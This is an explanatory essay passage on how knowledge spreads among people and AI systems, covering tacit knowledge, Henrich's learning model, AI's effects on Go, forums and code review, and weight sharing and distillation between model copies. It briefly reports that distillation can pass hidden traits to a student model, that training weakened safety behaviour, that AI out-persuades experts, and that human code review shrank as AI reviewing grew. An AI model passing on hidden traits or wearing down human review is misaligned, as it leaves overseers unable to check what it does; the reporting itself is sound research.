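Some knowledge never gets into the network's records. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but have not written down, and often cannot. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to state the rule she follows. Laboratory work also depends on this kind of skill.

The sociologist Harry Collins documented a good example in physics. Around 1980 a group in Moscow measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after someone strikes it, which is useful for building gravitational-wave detectors. For about twenty years Western groups could not reproduce the measurement from the published papers. A team in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after researchers from Glasgow and Moscow had spent time in each other's laboratories. Among other things, the Scottish physicists learned how to grease the thread that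 held the crystal, which one of the Russians did by drawing it across the bridge of his nose.

A longer paper could have mentioned the grease, but the Russians didn't know how much it mattered to readers elsewhere, and authors cannot list everything they do. In other cases even the experts don't know what makes their method work. In the 2000s the United States needed to make more of a classified material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and most of the people who had run it had left. When engineers rebuilt the process, the product was not right. They eventually discovered that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential. The original workers had never known this, so interviewing them could not have supplied the missing step.

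Cases like these make it unlikely that a human or an AI could learn everything civilization knows how to do from published material alone. It is hard to say how much that material leaves out. People can turn some tacit knowledge into text or video once they know it matters, and a capable learner can rediscover some of it by experiment. Both take time and access to the physical process.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

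The first COVID-19 vaccines show that a well-connected network may spend little of the total time exchanging information. Zhang Yongzhen's group in Shanghai had the genome of SARS-CoV-2 by 5 January 2020, but the Chinese health authorities had restricted publication. On 11 January Edward Holmes, a colleague in Sydney, posted the sequence online with Zhang's agreement, making it available to laboratories worldwide. By 13 January Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of their vaccine.

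| Step for the Moderna vaccine | Dates | Days | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design from the posted genome | 11 to 13 January 2020 | 2 | Information |
| First batch, safety checks and permission to test it | 13 January to 16 March | 63 | Production and regulation |
| Early trials, up to the start of the large one | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | Experiment |
| Large trial, up to its first result | 27 July to 16 November | 112 | Experiment |
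| Further follow-up and US authorization | 16 November to 18 December | 32 | Experiment and regulation |

Design took only two days, less than 1 percent of the 342, because the researchers could draw on decades of earlier work. The vaccine consists of genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make the virus's spike protein. Researchers studying a related coronavirus had already found that changing two of the protein's building blocks would hold it in the right shape, and others had worked out how to get such instructions into cells without causing severe inflammation. The network had kept this knowledge and passed it on, so the two days show how well it works when the right people are ready to use what they receive.

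More information would not have made the large trial much faster. Moderna gave 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and waited for some of them to catch the disease. The first result rested on 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. If fewer people had been catching the virus that autumn, the wait would have been longer. Researchers could have shortened it by infecting volunteers on purpose, so part of the delay was an ethical choice. Governments shortened other steps by paying companies to build up production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

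Vaccine distribution depended on production and politics. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, but in low-income countries fewer than one in ten had. Wealthy governments had bought much of the early supply in advance, and India, a major producer, held back exports during its own outbreak. Moderna had promised not to enforce its patents during the pandemic, and its vaccine's genetic sequence was public, but the company did not share its manufacturing methods, so the South African company Afrigen had to work out its own. In February 2022, Afrigen announced that it had made a version of Moderna's vaccine at laboratory scale, far below the scale needed to supply a country.

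Better learning can speed up more than the first step. Once scientists knew which immune responses were associated with protection, regulators could approve updated vaccines with much less testing. In August 2022 the United States authorized new boosters without another trial of tens of thousands of people. Knowledge can therefore remove the need for some experiments, though in this case it came largely from earlier ones. Faster learning would also save a larger share of the total time in mathematics and programming than in medicine, because mathematicians and programmers can often check an idea without a factory or a patient.

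### Comparison with an Upper Paleolithic network

| Dimension | Upper Paleolithic network | Modern network without AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Number of learners | Perhaps 1,500 people in western and central Europe early in the period | 6.3 billion people online, and about 12 million full-time researchers |
| Connection | Mostly neighbouring bands, with rare links over 600 to 700 km | Anyone online can reach anyone else, if they share a language |
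| Fidelity of copying | Demonstration and memory, with some loss at each handover | Exact for text and files, but tacit skills still need demonstration |
| Speed | News travels at walking pace, and mastery takes years | News travels in seconds, and mastery takes years |
| Retention | Living memory and surviving objects | Archives, although unwritten skills can still disappear |
| Separation | Distant regions may have had little contact for long periods | 2 billion people offline, and barriers of secrecy and language |

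The figure of 1,500 comes from Isabell Schmidt and Andreas Zimmermann's 2019 estimate for the Aurignacian, which ranges from about 800 to 3,300. The modern network has about four million times as many learners, but in Henrich's formula, β ln *N* − α, improvement grows only with the logarithm of their number. If the copying loss α is again six times the variation β, a population of 1,500 improves a skill by 1.3β per generation, and one of 6.3 billion by 16.6β, about thirteen times as much. But hardly any skill has billions of learners. A scientific speciality with 10,000 members would improve by 3.2β. Halving the copying loss among the original 1,500 people would help more, raising their improvement to 4.3β.

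These numbers are only illustrative, because the model assumes that everyone can copy the best practitioner, which is only partly true even now. Still, they suggest that writing and teaching may have contributed more to some skills than population growth did. The formula also measures improvement per generation of learners, while modern researchers can build on a published result within months.

The modern network is far ahead on connection and retention, and on fidelity for anything people can write down. It has improved least in how quickly one person learns. The Arctic hunters needed many years to reach their best, and a surgeon today is often past thirty before she operates unsupervised. She has much more to learn from than the hunters had, but she still has to learn it with a human brain, and her successor has to start from the beginning.

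## Do AI tools make people learn better together?

A human baseline without AI tools is already out of date. People now use these tools in research, programming and ordinary office work, and "human-level" ability rises whenever the tools improve. Grace therefore compares AI agents with people who have the latest tools. She argues that if agents are only slightly ahead of these people, there is less reason to hand things over to the agents. Any loss of human control would then be slower and easier to prevent by other means, such as subsidies for human involvement. She does not claim that people with the latest tools would beat the agents.

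Grace accepts that agents would keep some advantages, such as the ease of using one's own mind instead of a device. In her example, someone who multiplies quickly in their head will do it all day and may buy cheaper groceries, but everyone uses a calculator for a large financial decision, where the few extra seconds make no difference.

Grace wrote this in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Companies have since begun to sell the same models both as chat tools and as agents. This makes it less likely that agents will have abilities that people can't get as tools, but it also makes the comparison harder to interpret. A person whose tool is an agent that does nearly all the work keeps up mostly because of the agent.

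A tool can also improve people's results without teaching them anything. Someone with a calculator does sums faster but is no better at doing them without it. For AI to improve human collective learning, people have to learn some of what it finds and pass it on, or at least use AI to make discoveries they can share.

### Discoveries that people took from machines

The best long record of people learning from AI comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs soon followed. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. It used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate the player's chance of winning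 after each move and compare it with the chance after KataGo's own choice. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves, so the team looked at situations where memory would not help. About 60 percent of human moves differed from KataGo's preferred move, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though nearly every game had reached a new sequence by move 21. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier, and their new moves got better. Before AI, a move that broke with all recorded games was on average 0.61 points worse on the team's quality index than a familiar one. Afterwards the difference was only about 0.09.

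The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so something else may have contributed to the improvement. But after a long flat stretch, the timing would be a remarkable coincidence if the programs had played no part. The effect on openings seems to have been smaller. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on mixed groups of people and AI, cites the long-run study of Go openings, which found only a modest and short-lived disruption compared with four centuries of play. Both findings can be right, since players may choose better moves without using a wider range of openings.

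Go professionals study full time and can replay a program's games as often as they like. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary people could learn a machine's discovery and preserve it after the machine was gone. Its 1,155 paid participants each chose ten moves through a network of links, each worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses, because only that route led to the 400-point links. People rarely try it because they dislike losses.

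The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight first-generation players were machines running a learning algorithm. The algorithm trained on 1,000 networks in the five minutes that people took to practise on six. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, picked one, and copied that player's moves before playing alone. Players knew that some of the others might be machines, but not which ones.

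One of the 600 people in the all-human populations found the strategy unaided. When machines were among the founders, people in every generation used it in 9 of the 15 populations. In the other six, people learned it from the machines but later generations lost it. Every network was new, so players had to learn a general approach rather than a list of moves. In each generation, about 30 to 50 percent could describe the strategy in writing. The benefit faded over later generations. The first generation after the machines scored about 405 points more than its all-human counterpart, and the fourth scored about 229 more.

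Brinkmann and colleagues think a machine's discovery will last in a human population if people were unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works. In their simulation, the benefit disappeared when learners chose their teachers at random instead of by score. Many useful discoveries may be impossible for people to learn. DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, but biologists have not gained a new intuition for protein folding from it. They can use its predictions only while someone keeps the program or its output available.

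### Groups that mix people and AI

The machines in that experiment took part only in the first generation, whereas people at work usually keep using AI. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) used a word game to study continuing contact with AI. In each chain, ten players took turns searching for a hidden word, such as "compass". Each player made ten guesses, received a score for how close each guess was in meaning to the hidden word, and passed the best guess to the next player. Some chains consisted of people, some of the Google model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some of a random mixture of the two. The people in the mixed chains did not know that AI might be involved.

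At each round, the researchers recorded the best score reached so far, then averaged these scores over all rounds. Mixed chains averaged about 88 and AI-only chains 65, on a scale where the hidden word scored about 202. All-human chains fell in between. They started more slowly than the mixed chains but had caught up by the last two rounds, so adding AI saved time more than it improved the final answer.

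The AI-only chains did badly because in 99 percent of rounds the players guessed a word close to the one they had received, however poor it was. People who received a poor word were more likely to try something quite different. In the mixed chains, the AI players did much better than they had among themselves, while the people did about as well as they had without AI. Some of the benefit came from variety, since chains that combined Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 73. GPT-5.1 alone did no better than Gemini alone, so the problem was not confined to one company's model.

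These results probably apply more to one-word guessing by models from 2025 than to research. Scientists can explain why an idea looks promising, and newer models may search more widely. But the review by Youngblood and colleagues describes a similar pattern in storytelling. Networks of AI agents that rewrote each other's stories at first produced more varied work than mixed networks of people and AI agents, but the mixed networks overtook them over successive generations. The agents kept little of the stories they received, while people preserved characters and plots for others to build on. The reviewers conclude that the outcome depends on who is in a group, in what proportions, and how they are connected. They also warn that nearly all the evidence comes from individuals or pairs, so nobody knows how far it applies to a whole profession.

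### When everyone asks the same model

An idea can be unusual for the person who has it and still be the same as everyone else's. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Without AI, every idea was different. With ChatGPT, 94 percent of the ideas overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In another study, each person's own list of ideas was about as varied with ChatGPT as with a different aid, but the group's ideas as a whole were less varied. In Henrich's formula, nine people who invent the same toy contribute little more than one person would.

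In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) used Henrich's model to work out what this could do over many generations. They distinguish two ways of using AI. Someone who uses it as a complement asks for suggestions but does most of the work herself, while someone who uses it as a substitute lets it produce most of the result. They assume that both uses reduce the copying loss α, because AI helps people do competent work, and the variation β, because it helps everyone in similar ways. In their model, substitution reduces both by more.

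In one of their cases, complementary use cuts the copying loss by 20 percent and the variation by 5 percent, while substitution halves both. By the formula β ln *N* − α, the scientific speciality of 10,000 people in the earlier example improves by 3.2β per generation without AI. The improvement rises to about 4.0β if all its members use AI as a complement and falls to 1.6β if they all use it as a substitute.

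People might still choose substitution, because it gives each of them better results straight away. In the simulation, complementary use overtook substitution only after 18 generations. When everyone could learn from everyone else, people copied whoever was doing best, and substitution took over. Complementary use won only when people learned mostly from their own group, which gave the group time to benefit from its greater variety. Some separation between groups could therefore help them learn, for the same reason that Muthukrishna and Henrich worry about everyone copying the same successful person.

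Complementary use can also do harm in the model. In another of the team's cases, it cuts variation by half but copying loss by only 20 percent. The speciality in the example would then slowly lose skill, though it would have improved without AI. The outcome depends on how much AI reduces each quantity, and Zhong and colleagues assumed these amounts rather than measuring them. They also acknowledge that few researchers have tested Henrich's model directly.

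The model also leaves out speed. Zhong and colleagues mention that people who use AI might get through rounds of learning faster, which could easily reverse the result. If substitution halves the improvement in each round but lets people complete three rounds in the time of one, skill grows one and a half times as fast as without AI. Nobody has measured this trade-off in a real profession.

Science does show some narrowing. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics and 22 percent less engagement by scientists with one another's work. The researchers think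 AI draws scientists towards questions that already have plenty of data. Much of the period studied came before chatbots, so the result mainly concerns older forms of machine learning. Ambitious scientists may also have adopted AI sooner, in which case AI would account for only part of their success.

AI tools can also reduce what people add to the public record. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) studied Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. It compared the site with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to the other sites. By the end of 2025, Stack Overflow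 was getting a few thousand new questions a month, down from about 100,000 when ChatGPT appeared.

A programmer who asks a model instead probably gets her answer sooner, and may learn more because she can ask follow-up questions. But other programmers cannot read the conversation, correct it or find it years later. Each programmer might learn faster while their shared archive stops growing. The harm depends on whether the solutions appear elsewhere, such as in published code, and on how many of the missing questions the site had already answered.

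Relying on a common source can also spread its mistakes. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment with a neural network trained on human judgments that leaned one way, 53 percent to 47. The network amplified this bias to 65 percent. New participants who worked with it started out balanced and ended up at 61 percent, while a similar chain made up only of people did not amplify the bias.

More output can sometimes make up for lower quality. The same review reports that the number of new books on Amazon roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. Enough of the new books were still reasonably good that economists estimated the overall benefit to readers was about 7 percent higher. But this assumes readers can find the good ones, and in technical work somebody has to check the output before others rely on it.

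### More code, but less human review

Software development shows what happens when people produce more than their colleagues can read. Programmers usually submit changes as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before the changes become part of the shared code. Reading pull requests catches mistakes and is one of the main ways team members learn what the others are doing.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

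The company reached its target in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by about 1.46. Output rose by roughly 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. Two stricter methods give smaller and less certain estimates, but they may count some of AI's benefit as part of the general trend. The pull requests also got larger, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

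Human review did not keep up as the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Meanwhile, the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

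The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks. These measures would miss slower problems, such as code that nobody on the team understands well enough to modify a year later. The company may have replaced code review fairly well as a way to catch errors, but lost some of what developers learned from it. This loss is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not measure how well developers knew one another's code.

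Other companies may have managed better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. Throughout the period, about 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI use received human review. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. This difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a minority of very active contributors caused most of it.

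Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied whether the additional code became finished software. They tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted every type of tool, including agents that work unsupervised until they finish a task.

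| Stage of production | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage, from more than seventeen times as much code to 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily AI output can replace that work. At zero, the two are useless without each other, like left and right shoes, and at high values one can largely replace the other.

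At that value, even unlimited code would produce only a limited increase in software. Suppose that a release depends equally on code and on human checking, and that one unit of each produces one unit of output. With *x* units of code and the same amount of checking, a standard production function gives

output = (½*x*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and even an infinite amount would raise it by only 26 percent. The equal shares are an illustration, but there would be a limit with any shares as long as people do some of the checking. If AI did all the checking, the limit would disappear, though people might understand even less of what they were using.

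More software does not necessarily mean more use, either. Demirer and colleagues also studied four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps has increased since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. A larger share of them failed to reach even a modest audience. Either many of the additional apps were poor, or people could not find the good ones, and we cannot tell which from the data. In both cases, the supply of apps grew faster than their use, much as scientists already publish far more articles than anyone can read.

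### Do people with tools still match AI alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of people or AI alone. Compared with that better performer, the combination tended to do better where people outperformed the AI and worse where the AI outperformed people.

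One likely reason is that a person has to know when to overrule the AI, and someone less accurate than the AI will often overrule it when it is right. Accepting every answer would avoid this, but then the person adds nothing and slows the AI down. The systems in these experiments are now old, but the problem probably gets worse as AI improves, because overruling it is less often a good idea.

This limits Grace's argument. Giving people the same abilities as agents keeps the gap small only if the people add something or don't interfere. People did add something in the word game, where the mixed chains clearly beat the AI-only ones. Grace also points out that AI cannot get far ahead in tasks with little room for improvement. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and chaos in the atmosphere probably prevents AI from forecasting the weather much further ahead than people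 can.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a similar argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

The persuasion half of the prediction now looks doubtful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This does not quite refute the prediction, because giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interests. Experts would also be harder to beat if they had the same AI to help them. But a canvasser who reads out an AI's arguments would be another example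 of someone keeping up by letting the AI do the work.

The prediction about forecasting has held up better so far. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, still beat the best AI model on its ForecastBench test. It estimated that models would catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued. Catching up would not by itself disprove the prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better. AI also helps human forecasters. In an experiment with 991 people by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people who could consult a leading language model of the time were roughly a quarter more accurate than those given a weaker one.

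Chess suggests how such a partnership might end. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but this match ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. Some of their opponents were grandmasters with their own computers, but the amateurs were better at deciding which positions to examine and which program to trust.

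For some years, a strong team of people and computers could beat a computer alone at chess. As the programs improved, people found fewer mistakes to correct, and by the late 2010s even a grandmaster could add little to the best programs' moves in an ordinary game. Correspondence chess still lets players use computers and take days over a move, and nearly all of its top-level games now end in draws. Human players have continued to learn from the programs but have not caught up with them.

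Human partners will probably remain useful in research for longer than they did in chess, perhaps permanently. A chess program has access to the whole position and can play millions of games against itself, so a human partner has no information that it lacks. A laboratory scientist knows things about her materials and equipment that nobody has written down, and she can run experiments to find out more. As long as AI systems depend on people for such knowledge, a scientist with AI tools can do things that the AI cannot do alone. In mathematics and programming, where an AI can often test its own ideas, people may not keep that advantage for long.

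## What could AI copies share that people cannot?

Even with AI tools, a scientist learns with a brain that nobody can copy, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI model in minutes, including skills that nobody has written down. The other three ways for instances of a model to pass on what they learn are averaging changes to their weights, training one model on another's outputs, and leaving each other notes.

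### Four ways to pass on learning

A model's weights are the numbers in its neural network that store what it learned in training. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Anyone who loads the weights on suitable computers gets an instance with the same abilities, and AI companies do this routinely to serve many users at once. Copying the weights transfers everything the model can do, including tacit knowledge that nobody can put into words. But if two instances later learn different things, copying one leaves out what the other learned.

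Weight sharing does combine what different copies learn. Its best-known advocate is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He explained it to the comedian Jon Stewart in an October 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post:

1. A developer loads the same weights onto, say, a thousand computers.
2. Each copy processes different data, and the training algorithm calculates how to change each weight to reduce that copy's errors.
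3. The computers exchange these proposed changes and average them.
4. Every copy applies the average, so all the copies are identical again and can repeat the process.

If three copies propose changing a weight by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04, all three change it by the average, +0.02. The copies have to see different data because on the same data they would all propose the same change. They also have to start out identical because what a weight does depends on the other weights. In two separately trained networks that recognise birds equally well, a weight that helps to detect beaks in one may help to detect feet in the other. In 2017 Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google averaged pairs of networks that read handwritten digits. The averaged network performed well if both had started from the same random weights and badly if they had not.

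People cannot do this because no two brains have the same connections. According to Hinton in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, computers that exploit the quirks of their own hardware cannot do it either, so their knowledge is lost with the machine unless another learns to mimic its outputs. The summary of his 2025 University of Bristol talk, the *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, says that averaging makes digital systems "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

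Developers train nearly all large models this way, so Hinton's argument explains well how a chatbot came to know so much more than any one person. It explains less well what instances learn after release. Hinton has compared digital copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. A critic in OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") objects that released models do not update their weights as they talk to people. They only seem to learn because the software saves earlier conversations and feeds them back to the model. The critic also asks what happens if one copy's experience would raise a weight and another's would lower it.

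Averaging settles such conflicts by compromise. This works well in training, where copies take many small steps and most disagreements are noise, but less well for a rare discovery. If one copy in a thousand would raise a weight by 0.01 and the others would leave it unchanged, the average change is 0.00001. Developers can take larger steps or give that copy more influence, but then something has to identify which copy made the discovery. In Henrich's model, learners imitate the best person available, whereas averaging gives every copy the same compromise.

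Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The two can have different structures. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model to improve the reasoning of smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. Hinton calls education by mimicry "a slow and painful process", but a digital student can process those examples far faster than a person could. The teacher can also supply the probability it gave to every alternative word, which no human teacher can do. But a smaller student usually learns only part of the teacher's ability.

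Distillation can also pass on traits that are not visible in the text. In a 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, a model instructed to favour owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those lists came to favour owls too. The preference generally carried over only when both models had started from the same base model.

Finally, instances can share notes, such as a memory file, a record of past attempts, or a library of instructions for recurring tasks. Any model or person able to read the notes can use them. But notes take up room in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once, and each new instance has to read them again.

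| Method | What passes between instances | Must the models be identical? | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | All the weights | The copy is identical by definition | Universal among companies that serve models |
| Weight sharing | Averaged changes to the weights | They need the same structure and a common starting point | Standard in training, rare between instances at work |
| Distillation | Outputs that the student learns to reproduce | No | Common, especially for making smaller models |
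| Shared notes | Text, records and small programs | No | Common among AI agents |

### Learning after deployment

Most commercial models keep their weights fixed while people use them, and developers add new knowledge when they train the next version. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to let models learn continually. The main obstacle is "catastrophic forgetting", in which an update that improves one ability damages others that depend on the same weights. In one study it describes, models with one to seven billion weights got worse at reasoning and reading comprehension with further training, and the larger ones declined more. In another, training on a series of new tasks weakened models' safety behaviour. A company therefore has good reason to test an update before millions of people use it.

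Forgetting may be partly solvable. Hou and colleagues report that some of the apparent loss is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the task. Models also forget less when they train on their own attempts, or when developers mix some of the old training text with the new. According to Workday, Hinton thinks current models have a deeper limitation because they lack "fast weights", connections that change quickly enough to store what has just happened.

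The rule of fixed weights already has exceptions. In September 2025 the company Cursor said it was releasing new versions of its code-completion model several times a day, each trained on which suggestions programmers had accepted or rejected. This is close to what Hinton describes, although it was one specialised model with unusually quick and plentiful feedback.

Agents can also improve a good deal without changing their weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents an external memory that drew on verdicts on whether they had succeeded and corrections supplied afterwards. With this memory, the model Mistral Large succeeded in a single try 2.6 times as often as with a fixed reference library. The memory also led to success on 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

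*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning from notes with learning through weights. Sixteen instances of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, worked in parallel on each of 109 tasks, with the same weights and the same records of earlier attempts. The tasks came from four settings, which included fixing bugs in one code library and repairing queries to one financial database. The researchers scored the attempts at each task before letting the system learn from them, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

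Without learning, the instances succeeded 28.8 percent of the time. Records of earlier attempts raised this to 49.4 percent, and adding weight updates raised it to 51.6 percent. The records therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of the gain, though weight updates might matter more after thousands of tasks, when the records no longer fit in the context. Instances with records looked up less information, which is desirable, but they also often failed to inspect the new task or check their work. Weight updates that rewarded success partly corrected these failures.

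For now, agents share much of what they learn at work as text. They can write and read it much faster than people can, but people have shared knowledge this way for thousands of years. Weight sharing, the more unusual advantage, still happens mainly when a company trains or updates a model.

### The bandwidth comparison

AI copies can share more information by exchanging weights than people can in a conversation. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton as saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits". At 16 bits per weight, one full exchange is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

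For speech, the usual figure comes from Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, who found that languages carry about 39 bits a second. As CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) explains, the team recorded ten native speakers in each of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud. It then multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information in each syllable, which is higher when the syllable is harder to predict from the one before. A syllable that is as hard to guess as one of 32 equally likely options carries five bits. Spanish speakers say more syllables per second than Vietnamese speakers, but each syllable carries less. At this rate, one speaker would need

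1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 39 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 13,000 years

to say as many bits as one exchange of weights contains. A billion people speaking at once would need about seven minutes. The first figure compares an AI system with a person, and the second compares it with a large part of humanity. Neither is wrong, but writers who quote only the first make the advantage look a billion times larger than writers who quote only the second.

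The second figure overstates people's ability to share information in two ways. It compares a billion speakers with a single set of weights, and if a thousand copies each sent their own set, the speakers would need almost five days to convey as much. More importantly, no listener can follow a billion speakers. Each would hear only a small fragment, and hearing everything would still take one person 13,000 years. A copy that receives a new set of weights can use all of it at once.

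Comparing weights with speech is also unfair to people, because they have the internet. Over a fast data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second, two terabytes take 40 seconds, whether the file contains weights or scanned books. People can therefore send as much as AI systems can, but they take it in more slowly, because a person who receives a million books still has to read them.

The number of bits that copies exchange is also a poor measure of how much they have learned. Suppose a copy learns from a 6,000-word article, which takes up about 300,000 bits as plain text. The resulting change to a trillion 16-bit weights is about 50 million times as long, but everything it contains about the subject was already in the article or the model. The other copies could have read the article and calculated the same change themselves. Sharing weights saves them that work, which is valuable when there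 are millions of articles. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. On that estimate, the factual knowledge in a trillion weights amounts to at most an eighth of their file size.

The figure for speech has similar problems. It measures how unpredictable the syllables are, not what they mean. "Oranges and lemons cure scurvy" takes less than two seconds to say, so it carries fewer than 80 bits, but navies would have saved many sailors' lives by acting on it sooner. The figure also comes from people reading in their native language. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* finds a much lower rate in a second language, which many scientists use to talk to each other.

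A narrow channel such as language may have advantages. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, simulated codes that limit how much information the earlier part of a message contains about the later part. These codes split messages into fairly independent pieces that resemble words and phrases and are easy to recombine. Muthukrishna and Henrich consider recombination one of the main sources of new ideas. An exchange of weights has no such pieces to pick out and reuse.

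### Patel's case for AI firms

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Henrich, thinks people focus too much on how clever each AI will be and too little on what AI systems could do together. In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, he imagines companies staffed entirely by AI systems that can do anything a person can. He is only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

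The essay first argues that a company with an AI as good as its best engineer could run a million copies of it, each with the same judgment and tacit knowledge. Because one education would serve every copy, it would be worth giving the AI the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field. The company could also copy whole teams that worked well together, and copies of the chief executive could replace its middle managers. Patel calls the central version of this executive "mega-Sundar", after Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. It would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned through summaries, direct exchanges of the models' internal signals, or edits to its weights.

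Patel also expects such firms to evolve faster. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that excellent companies can't clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, who cannot be copied. An AI firm could copy itself along with its working culture, try variations, and keep the ones that did best.

Much of this depends on merging, the least developed part of the plan. Copying and distillation already work, but research on forgetting shows that it is still difficult to edit weights to add one insight without damaging others. Without reliable merging, a firm would still have its million engineers, but they would have to tell each other what they had learned, much as human colleagues do.

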